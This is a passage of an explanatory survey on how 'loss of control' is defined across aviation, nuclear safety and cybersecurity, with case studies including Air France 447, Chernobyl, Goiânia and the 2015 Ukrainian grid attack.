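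Belcastro and Foster cite a broader definition with no fixed numbers. It covers any uncommanded or inadvertent event in which the aircraft has an abnormal attitude, rate of attitude change, acceleration, airspeed or path. What is abnormal depends on the aircraft type and phase of flight. For example, a nose-down pitch of 9 degrees just above a runway would alarm any crew, but it does not pass the customary threshold.

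An upset is often one of the events leading to a loss of control, but it is seldom the first. Of the 126 accidents that Belcastro and Foster reviewed, 98 involved an upset, and only three began with one. Ice, wind, a fault or a crew mistake usually came first. An upset also doesn't always lead to a loss of control. For example, if a passing aircraft's wake rolls an airliner to 50 degrees, but the controls respond normally and the pilot levels the wings, the airliner has exceeded one envelope for a few seconds.

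### Losing control and regaining it

Organisations disagree about whether a loss of control can be temporary. In Bromfield and Landry's comparison, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, defined LOC-I in 2015 as accidents in which the crew could not maintain control, "resulting in an unrecoverable deviation from the intended flight path". The CAST/ICAO definition does not require the deviation to be unrecoverable, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses nearly the same wording. An older CAST definition, from 2000, refers to a significant, unintended departure from controlled flight and does not mention recovery either.

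Of the definitions Bromfield and Landry compare, only IATA's treats loss of control as unrecoverable, although they write that most current definitions do. Their claim that most earlier studies looked only at fatal accidents is better supported. Such studies miss the crews who recovered and can describe how. Bromfield and Landry therefore propose a definition under which a loss of control "may be recoverable". Recovery requires the crew to recognise what is happening and the aircraft to have enough height and control authority, meaning that its controls can still move it as required without breaking it.

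Kwatny and colleagues reach the same conclusion mathematically. They define the envelope as all the combinations of speed, attitude and motion that are acceptable in flight. Inside it they define a smaller "safe set", the largest region within which the controls can always keep the aircraft. An aircraft that is inside the envelope but outside the safe set will leave the envelope no matter how skilled the pilot is. For instance, its nose may be at an acceptable angle but rising too fast for the controls to stop it in time.

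They argue that, strictly speaking, control is lost when the aircraft leaves the safe set. The pilot may still be able to bring it back, so an aircraft "may be out of control and yet recoverable".

A simulation of a small-scale airliner shows how close normal flight can be to loss of control. With the controls held fixed, the aircraft settled into a steady turn at 90 feet per second. At 87, it swung violently from side to side as it descended. At 85, about its stalling speed, it fell steeply and erratically.

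Regulators in the United States and Europe require airline pilots to prepare for such situations through upset prevention and recovery training. Pilots learn to recognise an upset or a stall early and practise recovering from it, usually in a simulator. Practising recovery is useful because loss of control is not always final. NASA's Belcastro made the same point alongside a list of the signs of loss of control, writing that it "need not be unrecoverable".

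### Air France 447 and Qantas 72

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its pitot tubes, and the autopilot disconnected when the speed readings became unreliable. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It then fell for more than three minutes with its engines running and its control surfaces working.

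The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, concluded in its 2012 final report that the crew never identified the stall and so never made the inputs that could have ended it. Under the CAST/ICAO notes, a stall is a loss of control, and Bromfield and Landry name the flight as a prominent example of LOC-I. Because of the blocked tubes, analysts could also record it under icing, which includes ice on sensors. The BEA's finding implies that control was recoverable during the fall until too little height was left.

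Eight months earlier, on 7 October 2008, another A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72. A faulty unit sent the flight computers false readings of a high angle of attack, and they pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling. The captain pulled back on his control stick, at first without effect, but then the aircraft responded and he returned it to its altitude. A few minutes later it pitched down again, less sharply. More than 100 people were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling, but nobody died, and the crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

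The Australian Transport Safety Bureau titled its final report "In-flight upset". The nose had dropped to about 8 degrees below the horizon, short of the usual 10-degree threshold for an upset. The term still fits the broader definition, which also covers uncommanded events with abnormal acceleration.

For a few seconds, the Qantas crew could not make the aircraft do what they wanted, which is a loss of control in the ordinary sense. Analysts who follow the CAST/ICAO rule would probably still record only a component failure, because the dive resulted directly from the faulty unit and the computers' reaction to it. The category depends on the cause rather than the outcome, so they would have recorded the same thing if the aircraft had crashed, and Air France 447 would still have been a LOC-I incident if its crew had lowered the nose in time.

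### Accidents and deaths

Airlines had no LOC-I accidents in 2025, according to IATA (2026). This had happened only once before, in 2020. IATA counted 51 accidents of all kinds in 38.7 million flights. Eight were fatal, and 394 people on board died.

Earlier figures were much worse. Belcastro and Foster give the totals for 1999–2008. *Investigating Flight Envelope Variation Predictability of Impaired Aircraft using Least-Squares Regression Analysis* (2019) gives Boeing's totals for 2008–2017, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports IATA's totals for 2012–2016.

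| Period | Aircraft | LOC-I accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2008 | Commercial jets | 22 | 1,991 |
| 2008–2017 | Commercial jets | 14 | 1,129 |
| 2012–2016 | Jets and turboprops | 30 | 949 |
| 2025 | Jets and turboprops | 0 | 0 |

The rows come from separate counts and don't form a single series. IATA's count for five years is more than double Boeing's for ten, probably in large part because IATA includes turboprops, which have propellers driven by turbine engines. In one five-year period that Bromfield and Landry cite, turboprops had 0.68 LOC-I accidents per million flights and jets had 0.09. Turboprops typically fly lower and slower than jets, and ice and gusts affect them more.

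Ninety percent of the LOC-I accidents in IATA's 2012–2016 data were fatal. IATA does not count a loss of control as an accident if the crew recovers without serious damage or a death, and its 2015 definition excludes recoverable deviations anyway. The 90% figure therefore does not measure a crew's chance of dying after losing control, and airline crews may have lost control in 2025 even though the figure for that year is zero.

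IATA may also have to revise its count of zero loss-of-control accidents if an investigation finds that the crew lost control in an accident now classed as "other end state". IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) uses this class for accidents that do not fit the standard categories, and for a growing number whose final investigation reports are missing or incomplete. Investigations routinely take more than a year.

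### Drones and lost links

American drone rules use the phrase "loss of control" more broadly. Section 107.19 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, 2016) requires the remote pilot of a small drone to ensure that losing control of it "for any reason" would not unduly endanger people, property or other aircraft. The pilot must also be able to direct the drone so that it complies with the rules.

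The section does not define loss of control. Stix and colleagues, who looked at how several industries use the phrase, interpret it here as a remote pilot's inability to command the aircraft. They list this separately from the other aviation meaning, deviation from the intended flightpath. Their interpretation fits the section's requirement that the pilot be able to direct the drone, and the phrase "for any reason" is broad enough to include a broken radio link as well as a broken propeller.

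A drone whose command link fails is said to have a "lost link", but it may still fly as programmed. Many drones return to their starting point, and one that was following a preprogrammed route may continue along it. Everything except the link can be working, and an observer on the ground might notice nothing unusual.

Under the CAST/ICAO categories, that flight is not LOC-I. In October 2011 the team added a note on unmanned aircraft, which covers hazardous outcomes when a drone deviates from its intended path in connection with a lost datalink. The note does not cover a lost link without a deviation. If a component failure directly caused the lost link, analysts record only the component failure, as they do for aircraft with pilots on board.

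A drone can also suffer a loss of control in the flightpath sense while its link is intact. If a gust flips it over and it tumbles towards the ground, the pilot's commands may still reach it, but it cannot carry them out.

The National Academies describe the link between a remote pilot and a drone as an inherent requirement for safe operation, even on preprogrammed flights that need no further input, because the pilot must be able to take direct command to avoid a collision or give way to other aircraft. If a rescue helicopter crosses the route of a drone that has lost its link, the pilot cannot move the drone out of the way, even if it is holding its course perfectly.

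## Loss of control in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers and regulators use "loss of control" for two kinds of event. One is a chain reaction that operators can no longer limit, which can destroy a reactor in seconds. The other is the loss of custody over radioactive material, for instance through theft or a hospital losing track of it. Lost material can sit in a cupboard for years without harming anyone, and the authorities make plans to recover it.

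Stix and colleagues found both meanings in their survey of other industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that writes nuclear safety standards, uses "loss of control" for both. According to the introduction to its standards, printed in the IAEA's *National Strategy for Regaining Control over Orphan Sources*, one aim of the standards is to reduce the likelihood of a "loss of control" over a reactor core, a chain reaction, a radioactive source or any other source of radiation.

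The loss need not be permanent under that phrase, and the meaning of control differs from item to item. Operators control a chain reaction if they can raise, lower or stop it. Nobody can change the rate at which a radioactive source decays, so controlling the source means knowing where it is and keeping people shielded or away from it.

### Reactivity and the chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. Engineers write k for the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Reactivity measures how far k is from 1:

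reactivity = (k − 1) ÷ k

A reactor's power is steady at zero reactivity, rises when reactivity is positive and falls when reactivity is negative. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core normally lowers reactivity.

People can control a reactor because a small share of the neutrons, about half a percent in the type used at Chernobyl, emerge seconds or even a minute late. Suppose k is 1.001 in a graphite reactor, where a generation of prompt neutrons lasts about a thousandth of a second. If all the neutrons were prompt, the power would multiply by 2.7 every second. The late neutrons slow this growth to about 2 percent a second, which leaves time to move the rods. Once reactivity exceeds the late share, called β, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, and the power can multiply many times over within seconds.

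The IAEA's design requirements for nuclear power plants list three fundamental safety functions: controlling reactivity, removing heat from the fuel and confining radioactive material. Operators can lose one of these functions while keeping another. At Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, the chain reaction stopped within seconds, but the cooling failed and much of the core melted. This may be why the IAEA's phrase lists the core and the chain reaction separately.

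### The reactor at Chernobyl

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. An advisory group to the IAEA published a first assessment that year, based on a Soviet account that blamed the operators. Its second assessment, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, puts more weight on the reactor's design and includes the findings of a Soviet commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg.

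The reactor was an RBMK-1000, in which graphite slows the neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and water carries away the heat. As more of the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so reactivity rises and the extra power boils still more water. The void coefficient measures how much reactivity changes for each percentage point of steam in the coolant.

For an RBMK with partly used fuel, the advisory group gives a coefficient of 0.0002 to 0.00025 and puts the effect of losing all the water at four to five times β. These figures imply that β was about 0.005. An increase of 20 to 25 percentage points in steam could therefore take the reactor from steady power to a chain reaction sustained by prompt neutrons alone, if nothing counteracted it. Other effects, chiefly the heating of the fuel, did counteract it in normal operation, but they were too weak on the night of the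 accident.

The control rods also had a flaw. Most had a length of graphite below the absorbing section, to keep water out of the space the absorber left when it moved up. With a rod fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel. Full insertion took 18 seconds, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the shutdown began by raising reactivity in the lower part of the core.

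Engineers had discovered this effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief design organisation told other plants that it would restrict how many rods they could withdraw completely, but it never did.

Operators had to keep a minimum "operating reactivity margin", the absorption available in the core expressed as a number of standard rods. If it fell to 15, they had to shut the reactor down. They thought the margin was for evening out the power across the core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. No instrument displayed the margin, and a computer about 50 metres from the control desk needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

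### The night of the test

The staff wanted to test whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could still power some of the cooling pumps. They began to reduce the reactor's power at 01:06 on 25 April, but the grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait, and they did not resume until 23:10.

At 00:28, while the operators were switching between automatic control systems, the reactor's thermal power fell from about 500 megawatts to about 30. The commission writes that the staff "failed to control the reactor", but it could not establish why. This was already a loss of control in the ordinary sense, although the drop itself endangered nobody. By 01:03 the operators had steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts.

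The operators' efforts to restore power made the reactor more dangerous. Xenon, a fission by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core, and they withdrew more control rods to compensate. The test plan specified 700 megawatts, but they went ahead at 200. By 01:07 they had all eight main pumps running instead of the usual six. With so much flow and so little power, the water entered the core only about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam near the bottom. At 01:22:30 the reactivity margin was equivalent to eight control rods, but engineers calculated this only after the accident.

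| Time on 26 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:23:04 | Operators cut off the turbine's steam, and four of the eight pumps begin to slow |
| 01:23:40 | The senior reactor control engineer presses the emergency shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms register a rapid rise in power, which passes 530 megawatts |
| 01:23:47 | Pressure in the steam system rises sharply |
| 01:23:49 | An alarm registers high pressure around the core, a sign of a burst fuel channel |
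| 01:24 | The operating log records severe shocks and rods that have stopped before reaching the bottom |

For the first 36 seconds of the test, the instruments showed nothing alarming. Water flow fell by 10 to 15 percent and steam increased slightly, but the power did not rise. The commission could not find out why the engineer pressed the button.

As the rods came down, the reaction weakened at the top of the core and intensified at the bottom. In one calculation, the power after 6.5 seconds was either 31 or 64 times its starting level, depending on a 20 percent variation in the assumed initial distribution. The higher figure would be 12,800 megawatts, four times the reactor's rated output.

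Fuel broke apart and turned the water it touched to steam. Several fuel channels burst, and the pressure shifted the structure that held them, jamming the control rods about halfway down. Water then boiled throughout the core, which raised reactivity further. The reactor's enclosure could withstand only about two burst channels, so it failed too. No one regained control before the explosion wrecked the core and ended the chain reaction. Two workers died that night and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

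### When it became too late

The commission believed that from about 00:30 nobody could have used the emergency shutdown without damaging the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. For most of the next hour, the reactor still responded as its operators intended. Kwatny and colleagues distinguish an aircraft's limits of acceptable operation from its "safe set", the region in which the controls can always keep it within those limits. In these terms, the reactor was within the limits but perhaps already outside the safe set.

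Even so, the explosion was not inevitable from 00:30. The damaging effect came from many rods entering together from the top, so operators who knew of the flaw could probably have brought the power down slowly, for example by lowering a few rods at a time or letting the xenon build up. The operators therefore lost the ability to shut down safely in an emergency almost an hour before they lost every other way to prevent the explosion.

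On the commission's account, the last chance to prevent the surge was just before 01:23:40. Once the control rods were moving, nothing done in the control room could have stopped it, because the rods were the fastest means of stopping the reaction and they were speeding it up. Inserting them fully took 18 seconds, and the surge took only a few.

This timing depends on the rods having started the surge. Soviet researchers considered 13 explanations and found that only the effect of the rods' graphite sections fitted the recorded data. The institute that had designed the reactor disagreed. In 1990 it calculated that the rods alone would not have damaged the fuel and suggested additional causes, such as failing pumps. The IAEA's advisory group called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and doubted that anyone would ever know for certain. If the pumps failed first, the last chance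 may have come slightly before the button was pressed, but the commission found no sign of a hidden surge in the records.

A reactor's design also affects whether operators can regain control of it. After the accident, the Soviet authorities doubled the minimum margin to 30 rods, added fixed absorbers to the core and required most rods to stay at least 1.2 metres inside it. These changes made a similar disturbance easier to stop, even if the operators reacted no faster.

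### Licensed material in American law

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses companies, hospitals and universities to hold radioactive material. Two neighbouring sections of its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations cover different ways of losing control over that material. Section 20.2201, *Reports of theft or loss of licensed material*, covers lost, stolen or missing material. Section 20.2202(b) requires licensees to report, within 24 hours of discovery, any event "involving loss of control of licensed material" that may have caused, or threatens to cause, a specified dose or release.

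The rule gives exact figures for the danger but does not define loss of control. The table below uses two units of radiation dose: the rem, which accounts for biological effect, and the rad, which measures the energy absorbed.

| Exposure of one person | Loss of control: report within 24 hours | Any event: report immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | More than 5 rems | 25 rems or more |
| Lens of the eye | More than 15 rems | 75 rems or more |
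| Skin, hands or feet | More than 50 rems | 250 rads or more |
| Possible intake from a release, over 24 hours | More than one annual limit | Five annual limits |

The three doses in the middle column equal a worker's annual limits, but here the person would receive them within a day. The duty to report applies once such a dose is threatened, even if nobody falls ill. For the higher doses in the last column, the rule does not mention loss of control, and the licensee must notify the regulator immediately whether or not it thinks it was in control.

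Loss of control can also occur when no material is missing. Suppose a technician winds a strong source out of its shielded container to photograph a weld, and the cable comes loose. The technician knows exactly where the source is but cannot return it to the container. If the source threatens to expose a passer-by to more than 5 rems, the 24-hour rule applies. If a thief steals the same source locked in its container, the source is missing but may never expose anyone.

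The deadline for reporting missing material depends on how much is missing relative to a quantity listed for each radioactive substance. A licensee must telephone immediately if at least 1,000 times the listed quantity is missing and people outside restricted areas could be exposed. If more than 10 times the listed quantity is missing, the licensee has 30 days to report whatever is "still missing at this time". The licensee therefore need not report a small loss under this section if it recovers the material within those 30 days. Within 30 days of making any required report, the licensee must also submit a written account that includes what it has done or will do to recover the material.

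### Orphan sources and Goiânia

The IAEA Safety Glossary defines an orphan source as a radioactive source outside regulatory control, either because it was never under such control or because someone abandoned, lost, misplaced, stole or transferred it without proper authorisation. The IAEA's earlier guidance, *Strengthening control over radioactive sources in authorized use* (2004), limits the term to sources hazardous enough to warrant regulation, which excludes trivial amounts.

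The definition concerns regulatory control, so a source stolen from a hospital is still an orphan even if the thief guards it better than the hospital did. The definition also includes sources that no regulator ever knew about, so "loss" describes some cases only loosely. An IAEA code of conduct allows for this by asking countries to plan for "gaining or regaining control".

A source can also be "vulnerable", which means that its owner still has it but the controls are too weak to ensure long-term safety and security. An unauthorised person could acquire such a source fairly easily.

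In September 1987 two scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, took apart a radiotherapy machine in an abandoned clinic. The machine contained a capsule of caesium-137 chloride with an activity of 50.9 terabecquerels (1,375 curies), according to a summary of the IAEA's investigation by the company RT Medical. The collectors broke the capsule open. The powder inside glowed blue, and over the next two weeks relatives and neighbours handled it and carried it through several districts.

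The scrapyard owner's wife suspected that the powder was making people ill and took what was left of it to a public health office, where a physicist identified the danger. Four people died, and doctors and technicians found contamination in 249 of the about 112,000 people they examined.

*The Radiological Accident in Goiânia* (IAEA, 1988) describes the source as "not under radiation protection surveillance". Under the later definition, it became an orphan source when its owners abandoned it, before the collectors arrived. This loss of control injured nobody while the capsule stayed intact inside its shielding, and the injuries began only after someone opened it.

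The IAEA reported in its Bulletin that more than 700 people took part in the response. They demolished houses, dug up contaminated soil and stored more than 3,000 cubic metres of waste. By mid-December, the authorities had lifted restrictions on the main contaminated areas. About 93 grams of the powder had spread through homes and streets and could not be put back in its capsule, so regaining control meant collecting the contaminated material, moving it to a guarded store and making the city safe to live in again.

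### Planning to regain control

The IAEA treats such losses as something governments can reverse. Its 2011 guide sets out a three-stage national strategy in which officials assess the problem, decide what to do first and carry out the plan. They compare registers with what they find on the ground and look for sources in places such as scrapyards, former military sites and areas of past conflict. They revise the strategy as they learn more.

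The guide ranks radioactive sources by the harm they could do, so that governments regain control over the most dangerous ones first. A strong source missing in a city calls for immediate action, while an industrial gauge that a factory still has but never entered in the national register can wait, even though both are failures of control.

Practical guidance is less complete than these plans suggest. Harris, Petoskey and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory call regaining control of orphan material challenging, and find limited guidance on the security problems that arise after someone finds it. Recovery can expose searchers to radiation or bring them into contact with smugglers.

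In 2025, countries reported 236 incidents to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, up from 147 in 2024, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The increase came from late reporting of older incidents, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported any. The total since 1993 is 4,626, which includes thefts, illegal possession, attempted sales, smuggling and improper disposal.

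Most of these incidents were probably not meant to cause harm. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 of them, or nearly 8 percent, likely involved trafficking or malicious use. Another 68 percent were unlikely to, and there was too little information to classify the remaining 24 percent. For 2024 alone, the IAEA (2025) counted three likely cases among the 147 incidents and could not classify 21.

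Recovery of stolen material is less common than the guidance might suggest. Of 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993, about 400 happened during authorised transport. According to figures in NEI Magazine, the material has not been recovered in more than 59 percent of those transport cases, or roughly 240. The database cannot show how much of the missing material has hurt anyone, since a stolen source may be lying undisturbed in its container.

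A lost radioactive source becomes less dangerous over time even if nobody finds it, but how quickly depends on the isotope. Iridium-192, which industry uses to inspect welds, loses half its activity in about 74 days, so a missing capsule retains only about 3 percent after a year. Caesium-137 takes about 30 years to lose half, so a lost capsule like the one in Goiânia can still be dangerous after the clinic that owned it has closed and the people who knew where it was are gone.

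## Loss of control in cybersecurity

American rules on personal data use "loss of control" much as nuclear regulators use it for missing material. Lost data are harder to recover than a lost radioactive source, however, because someone who finds a laptop can copy its files before returning it. Security specialists who protect factories and power grids use the phrase when operators can no longer command their equipment. This is closer to the sense used in aviation, except that the specialists assume an attacker is responsible.

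### Breaches of personal information

In January 2017, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies how to handle breaches of personally identifiable information, meaning information that can identify a particular person. OMB's *Preparing for and Responding to a Breach of Personally Identifiable Information* (2017) defines a breach as the "loss of control, compromise, unauthorized disclosure, unauthorized acquisition, or any similar occurrence" in which someone other than an authorised user "accesses or potentially accesses" the information, or an authorised user does so for an unauthorised purpose.

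OMB does not define "loss of control". The term most naturally means that an agency can no longer determine who has access to the information, whether or not anyone has looked at it. If a box of personnel files falls off a lorry, the agency has lost control of the files, even though it has disclosed nothing and perhaps nobody has acquired them. In their survey of other industries, Stix and colleagues summarise the cybersecurity meaning as unauthorised access to personal information. Their summary is too narrow, because OMB also counts potential access.

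Assuming that the two conditions apply to every item in the list, as OMB's examples suggest, there is a breach only if some access is still possible. If the box and its files burn, the agency has lost the files, but nobody can read them. That would be an "incident", OMB's wider term for anything that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, but not a breach.

OMB gives seven common examples of a breach, and five of them can happen without anyone meaning harm: a lost laptop, a box lost in shipping, an email to the wrong person, a conversation an outsider overhears, and a file someone posts on a public website by mistake. The other two are an insider who sells or spreads information and an intruder who gets into a computer system.

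The phrase "loss of control" was already in OMB's *Safeguarding Against and Responding to the Breach of Personally Identifiable Information* (2007), which also treated potential access as sufficient. But the 2007 definition referred to people "other than authorized users and for an other than authorized purpose". Read literally, the "and" excluded a tax clerk who looked up a neighbour's return out of curiosity, because the clerk was an authorised user. The 2017 definition requires only one of the two conditions, so it includes the clerk.

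Other federal bodies have adopted the 2017 wording. The Federal Privacy Council repeats it in its glossary, and IEEE's *Data Breach* quotes the same list from a catalogue of security controls by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The law firm Hunton notes that OMB's definition is broader than many others.

The *Privacy Breach* entry in NIST's glossary refers to "data" where OMB's definition refers to personally identifiable information, and it drops "potentially" from the condition about authorised users. Dropping "potentially" improves the definition. Almost any authorised user could misuse what they can see, so OMB's second condition excludes very little. NIST's version requires the user to actually access the data for an unauthorised purpose.

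### Harm and copies

A breach need not harm anyone. OMB tells agencies to assess the risk of harm separately, and the result affects how they respond, not whether a breach has occurred. Agencies consider how sensitive the information is, how likely it is that someone will read and use it, and whether anyone acted intentionally. If an official leaves an encrypted laptop in a taxi, the encryption lowers the estimated risk, but OMB does not exempt encrypted data from its definition of a breach.

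Staff must report a suspected breach without waiting for confirmation. Someone who loses a phone has to report it even if they expect to find it, because the agency may be able to erase it remotely and the police may be able to retrieve it. An agency's senior privacy official can waive this duty only in limited circumstances where the risk of harm is negligible. A loss of control can therefore require a report even if it lasts less than an hour.

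After an intrusion into a database, an organization can regain control of its system but cannot reliably regain control of the stolen information. Engineers can fix the vulnerability and change the passwords within a day, while copies of the data remain on computers they do not know about. A thief who promises to delete a copy cannot prove that no other copy exists. Similarly, erasing a lost phone restores control of its contents only if nobody has already copied them.

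Sometimes an agency can instead make the stolen copy worthless, for example by cancelling a health insurance number and issuing a new one. It cannot do the same for a family's medical history or a person's fingerprints, which may remain relevant for life. OMB therefore asks agencies to consider the "permanence" of the information, and warns that biometric data may later have uses that nobody has thought of yet. However quickly an agency repairs its system, how far it can recover from a breach depends partly on the kind of data it lost.

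### Four categories for industrial systems

Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical processes, for example by opening valves, switching circuit breakers or regulating furnaces. Their owners worry more about who can send commands to these systems than about who can read the information on them.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a knowledge base of "cyber adversary behavior" in attacks on these systems, called ATT&CK for ICS (MITRE, 2020). It lists 12 kinds of impact an attack can have. Six concern what operators can command or see, and the table below compares four of those six.

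| Category | What happens to the operators | When the interference ends |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of Control | They temporarily cannot adjust the process | They can command it again |
| Loss of Control | They cannot issue commands | They still cannot command it |
| Manipulation of Control | An attacker commands the process | The definition leaves this open |
| Loss of View | They cannot see the state of the process | They have to restore the view by hands-on work on site |

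MITRE's *Denial of Control* (2020) covers attacks that "temporarily prevent operators and engineers from interacting with process controls". The process may keep running, but not necessarily in the way operators want. In Dallas in 2017, for instance, emergency staff could not switch off a false siren alarm from their headquarters.

MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020, last modified May 2026) covers a "sustained" loss of control or a "runaway condition". Operators cannot issue "any commands", and they still cannot do so once the attacker's interference has subsided.

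Suppose an intruder blocks the connection between a control room and a pumping station. If the operators can control the pumps again as soon as the intruder stops, the attack caused a Denial of Control. If the intruder has also broken the device that receives the commands, the pumps will not respond until a technician replaces it, and the attack caused a Loss of Control.

The words about interference subsiding give a better test for distinguishing denial from loss than "temporarily" and "sustained", which suggest a difference in duration. By that test, if an intruder blocks the connection for a week and then gives up, the blockage is a denial of control, whereas damage that persists after the interference ends is a loss of control even if a technician with a spare device repairs it in an hour. Operators can use this test to judge whether expelling the intruder will be enough.

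A Loss of Control can occur without any damage to equipment. In attacks on American water utilities in 2026, intruders changed the passwords on internet-connected controllers, so the utilities could no longer control equipment such as water towers and sewage pumping stations. Even after removing the intruders, the operators would not have had the new passwords. MITRE notes that after such a change, the owner may have to reset a device to its factory settings or replace it.

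MITRE lists the malicious software attack on the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro as a Loss of Control, even though the company switched to manual operation. "Any commands" must therefore mean any commands sent through the control system. Operators who can turn a valve by hand have lost control in MITRE's sense, although they can still control the plant in the ordinary sense.

MITRE's *Manipulation of Control* (2020) covers attackers who command the process themselves. How long they do so depends on whether the operators notice. A student in the Polish city of Łódź did this to the tram network with a remote control. Four trams derailed, and the emergency stops that followed injured 12 people.

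In a Loss of View, operators lose information about the equipment rather than the ability to command it. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) describes the loss as sustained or permanent and says the equipment needs local intervention, such as a restart or manual operation. The process itself may be running normally. If every gauge in a control room goes blank while a boiler holds its pressure, the boiler is fine, but the operators would not know if something went wrong with it. Denial of View is the temporary counterpart, in which the display recovers once the interference stops. This parallel supports distinguishing Denial of Control from Loss of Control in the same way.

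### The German steelworks

*Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014*, a report by Germany's federal office for information security (BSI), describes a targeted attack on an unnamed German steelworks. Control components and entire installations failed more and more often, so the operators could not shut down a blast furnace in a regulated way. The furnace was in an undefined state, and the plant suffered massive damage.

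The BSI does not report when this happened, how long the operators were unable to control the furnace or how they regained control. Lee, Assante and Conway (2014), in *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack*, found no other public source for the incident. They rated the account 4 ("probably true") on a credibility scale of 0 to 5 because the BSI has reported accurately on other incidents. The translation they used did not specify the type of furnace, but the German text uses *Hochofen*, which means blast furnace.

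MITRE uses the steelworks attack as an example of Loss of Control. This is plausible because the broken components would presumably have stayed broken after the attackers left. But MITRE's definition requires that operators be unable to issue any commands even after the interference has stopped, and the BSI's account doesn't show whether this was the case.

The attackers may have commanded the furnace themselves, which would also make the incident a Manipulation of Control. Lee and colleagues conclude only that the operators may have suffered a loss of control and that "malicious control" was possible. They believe the attackers meant to cause the damage, partly because the BSI says the attackers knew the production process in detail, but do not know the motive.

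### Ukraine's power grid

The attack on Ukraine's grid on 23 December 2015 is much better documented. At about 3:30 p.m., operators at a regional electricity company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers at their substations. Intruders also opened breakers at two other companies at around the same time. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the number of substations affected at more than 50. About 225,000 customers lost power.

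The intruders also disabled the devices that the control rooms used to command the substations, and erased data that computers needed to start. American officials who interviewed the companies' staff concluded that this was an attempt to hinder repairs, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) from CISA, the U.S. cybersecurity agency. In 2021, CISA added that the U.S. government attributes the attack to the Russian state.

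The operators took their control systems offline, and the companies restored power within six hours by sending engineers to the substations to work the breakers by hand. In an early account cited in the SANS and E-ISAC analysis, one company reported that 30 substations were disconnected for three hours. More than two months after the attack, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely and were running the substations manually.

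How long the loss of control lasted therefore depends on what the operators were supposed to control. They regained control of the electricity supply in six hours, but regaining remote control took more than two months. Customers had power once the breakers were closed, but a company that has to send a crew to every breaker will respond more slowly to the next fault.

Both Idaho National Laboratory and MITRE place the attack under Manipulation, Denial and Loss of Control. Manipulation is the clearest, because the intruders opened the breakers. MITRE's explanations of the other two fit its definitions less well. MITRE gives the disabled devices as an example of Denial of Control, but they stayed disabled after the intruders had gone, so by MITRE's own test they belong under Loss. It also lists operators being unable to use their own peripherals, such as a mouse, under Loss of Control. These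 might have worked again as soon as the intruders disconnected, so they probably belong under Denial.

MITRE separates the effects more clearly for Industroyer, malware that attackers used against Kyiv's power grid in December 2016. Industroyer can temporarily block communication with equipment, which is a Denial of Control. It can also open breakers, which is a Manipulation of Control, and leave a computer system unusable, which is a Loss of Control. One attack can therefore have effects in several categories, and operators may need a different remedy for each.

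### Control passes to an adversary

All 12 impacts in MITRE's list are things an adversary does or tries to do. MITRE's introduction to the list describes an adversary who "is trying to manipulate, interrupt, or destroy" the systems and their surroundings. Security specialists generally assume that when an owner loses control, someone else gains it. Stix and colleagues found a similar idea in some American defence documents, in which loss of control means that an adversary takes control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon.

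The assumption affects how operators prepare. After the attack in Ukraine, CISA advised companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". Unlike a worn-out valve, an intruder can choose the worst moment to cause a failure and can damage the tools that engineers need to repair it. The intruders in Ukraine damaged such tools. Operators also have to keep the intruder out while they restore the system, or they may lose control of it again.

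An attacker may gain only some of the control that operators lose, or none of it. In a Manipulation of Control, the attacker can command the process, while in a Denial of Control, the attacker may only be able to stop the operators from commanding it. After a Loss of Control, there may be nobody who can command it. When the Ukrainian operators took their control systems offline, they gave up remote control to keep the intruders from using it.

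When someone steals data, the owner usually still has the original files and can use them as before. But the owner can no longer keep other people from using the data, and cannot disable the thief's copy.

Accidental data loss need not involve an adversary. If a laptop containing personal records goes missing on a train, the agency has lost control of the records even if nobody opens the laptop. Someone who receives a misaddressed email gains access to the information, but may not want it and may delete it unread. OMB's definition covers both cases because it includes potential access as well as actual access, whether or not anyone sought the information.

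A process can run away without anyone taking control of it. MITRE's definition mentions a "runaway condition", but only one that an adversary tries to cause, and even the adversary may be unable to control it.

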